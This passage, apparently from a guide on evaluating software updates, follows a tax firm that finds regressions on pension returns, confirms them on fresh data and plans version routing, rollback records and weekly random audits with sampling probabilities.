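The list of regressions, unlike the average, shows that the new version did worse on pension returns. Only 40 of the 400 returns involved pensions, but they account for 14 of the 24 regressions and two of the 36 fixes. Because the firm noticed this group after seeing the results, it checks the pattern on 40 fresh pension returns. Only the old version is correct on 12 of these and only the new version on two, so the regression is almost certainly real.

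On the other 360 returns, the new version made 34 fixes and 10 regressions, an improvement of 6.7 points. That figure is probably too favourable because the firm removed the worst group after seeing the results. The firm should therefore test fresh non-pension returns too. If the improvement holds, it can use the new version for most returns and keep the old one for pensions. The software should send each return to the right version automatically, because staff may not read a notice about pensions, and a prompt to "verify" did not help the students in the flight simulation.

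The firm also needs to be able to go back to the old version. It keeps that version running, saves a copy of the files before each job and records which version prepared each return. Going back will not correct returns already filed, but the firm can use the record to identify which ones to review.

Every week a reviewer checks 20 returns drawn at random, whether or not they look suspicious. If a new kind of error affects 5% of returns, a week's sample has a 64% chance of including at least one affected return, and three weeks' samples have a 95% chance. The reviewer must still recognise the error. The firm decides in advance how many errors would make it go back to the earlier version, for the same reason that it set the first rule before seeing any results.

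None of the experiments above tested these steps together, and the work could cost a small firm more than a minor update is worth. A person working alone can do a smaller version. She can draw 20 tasks from her history instead of from memory, use a script to hide which version produced each output, and keep the old version while she checks a few random results each week. Twenty tasks will reveal only a large difference, so being able to return to the old version matters more than the result of the first test.
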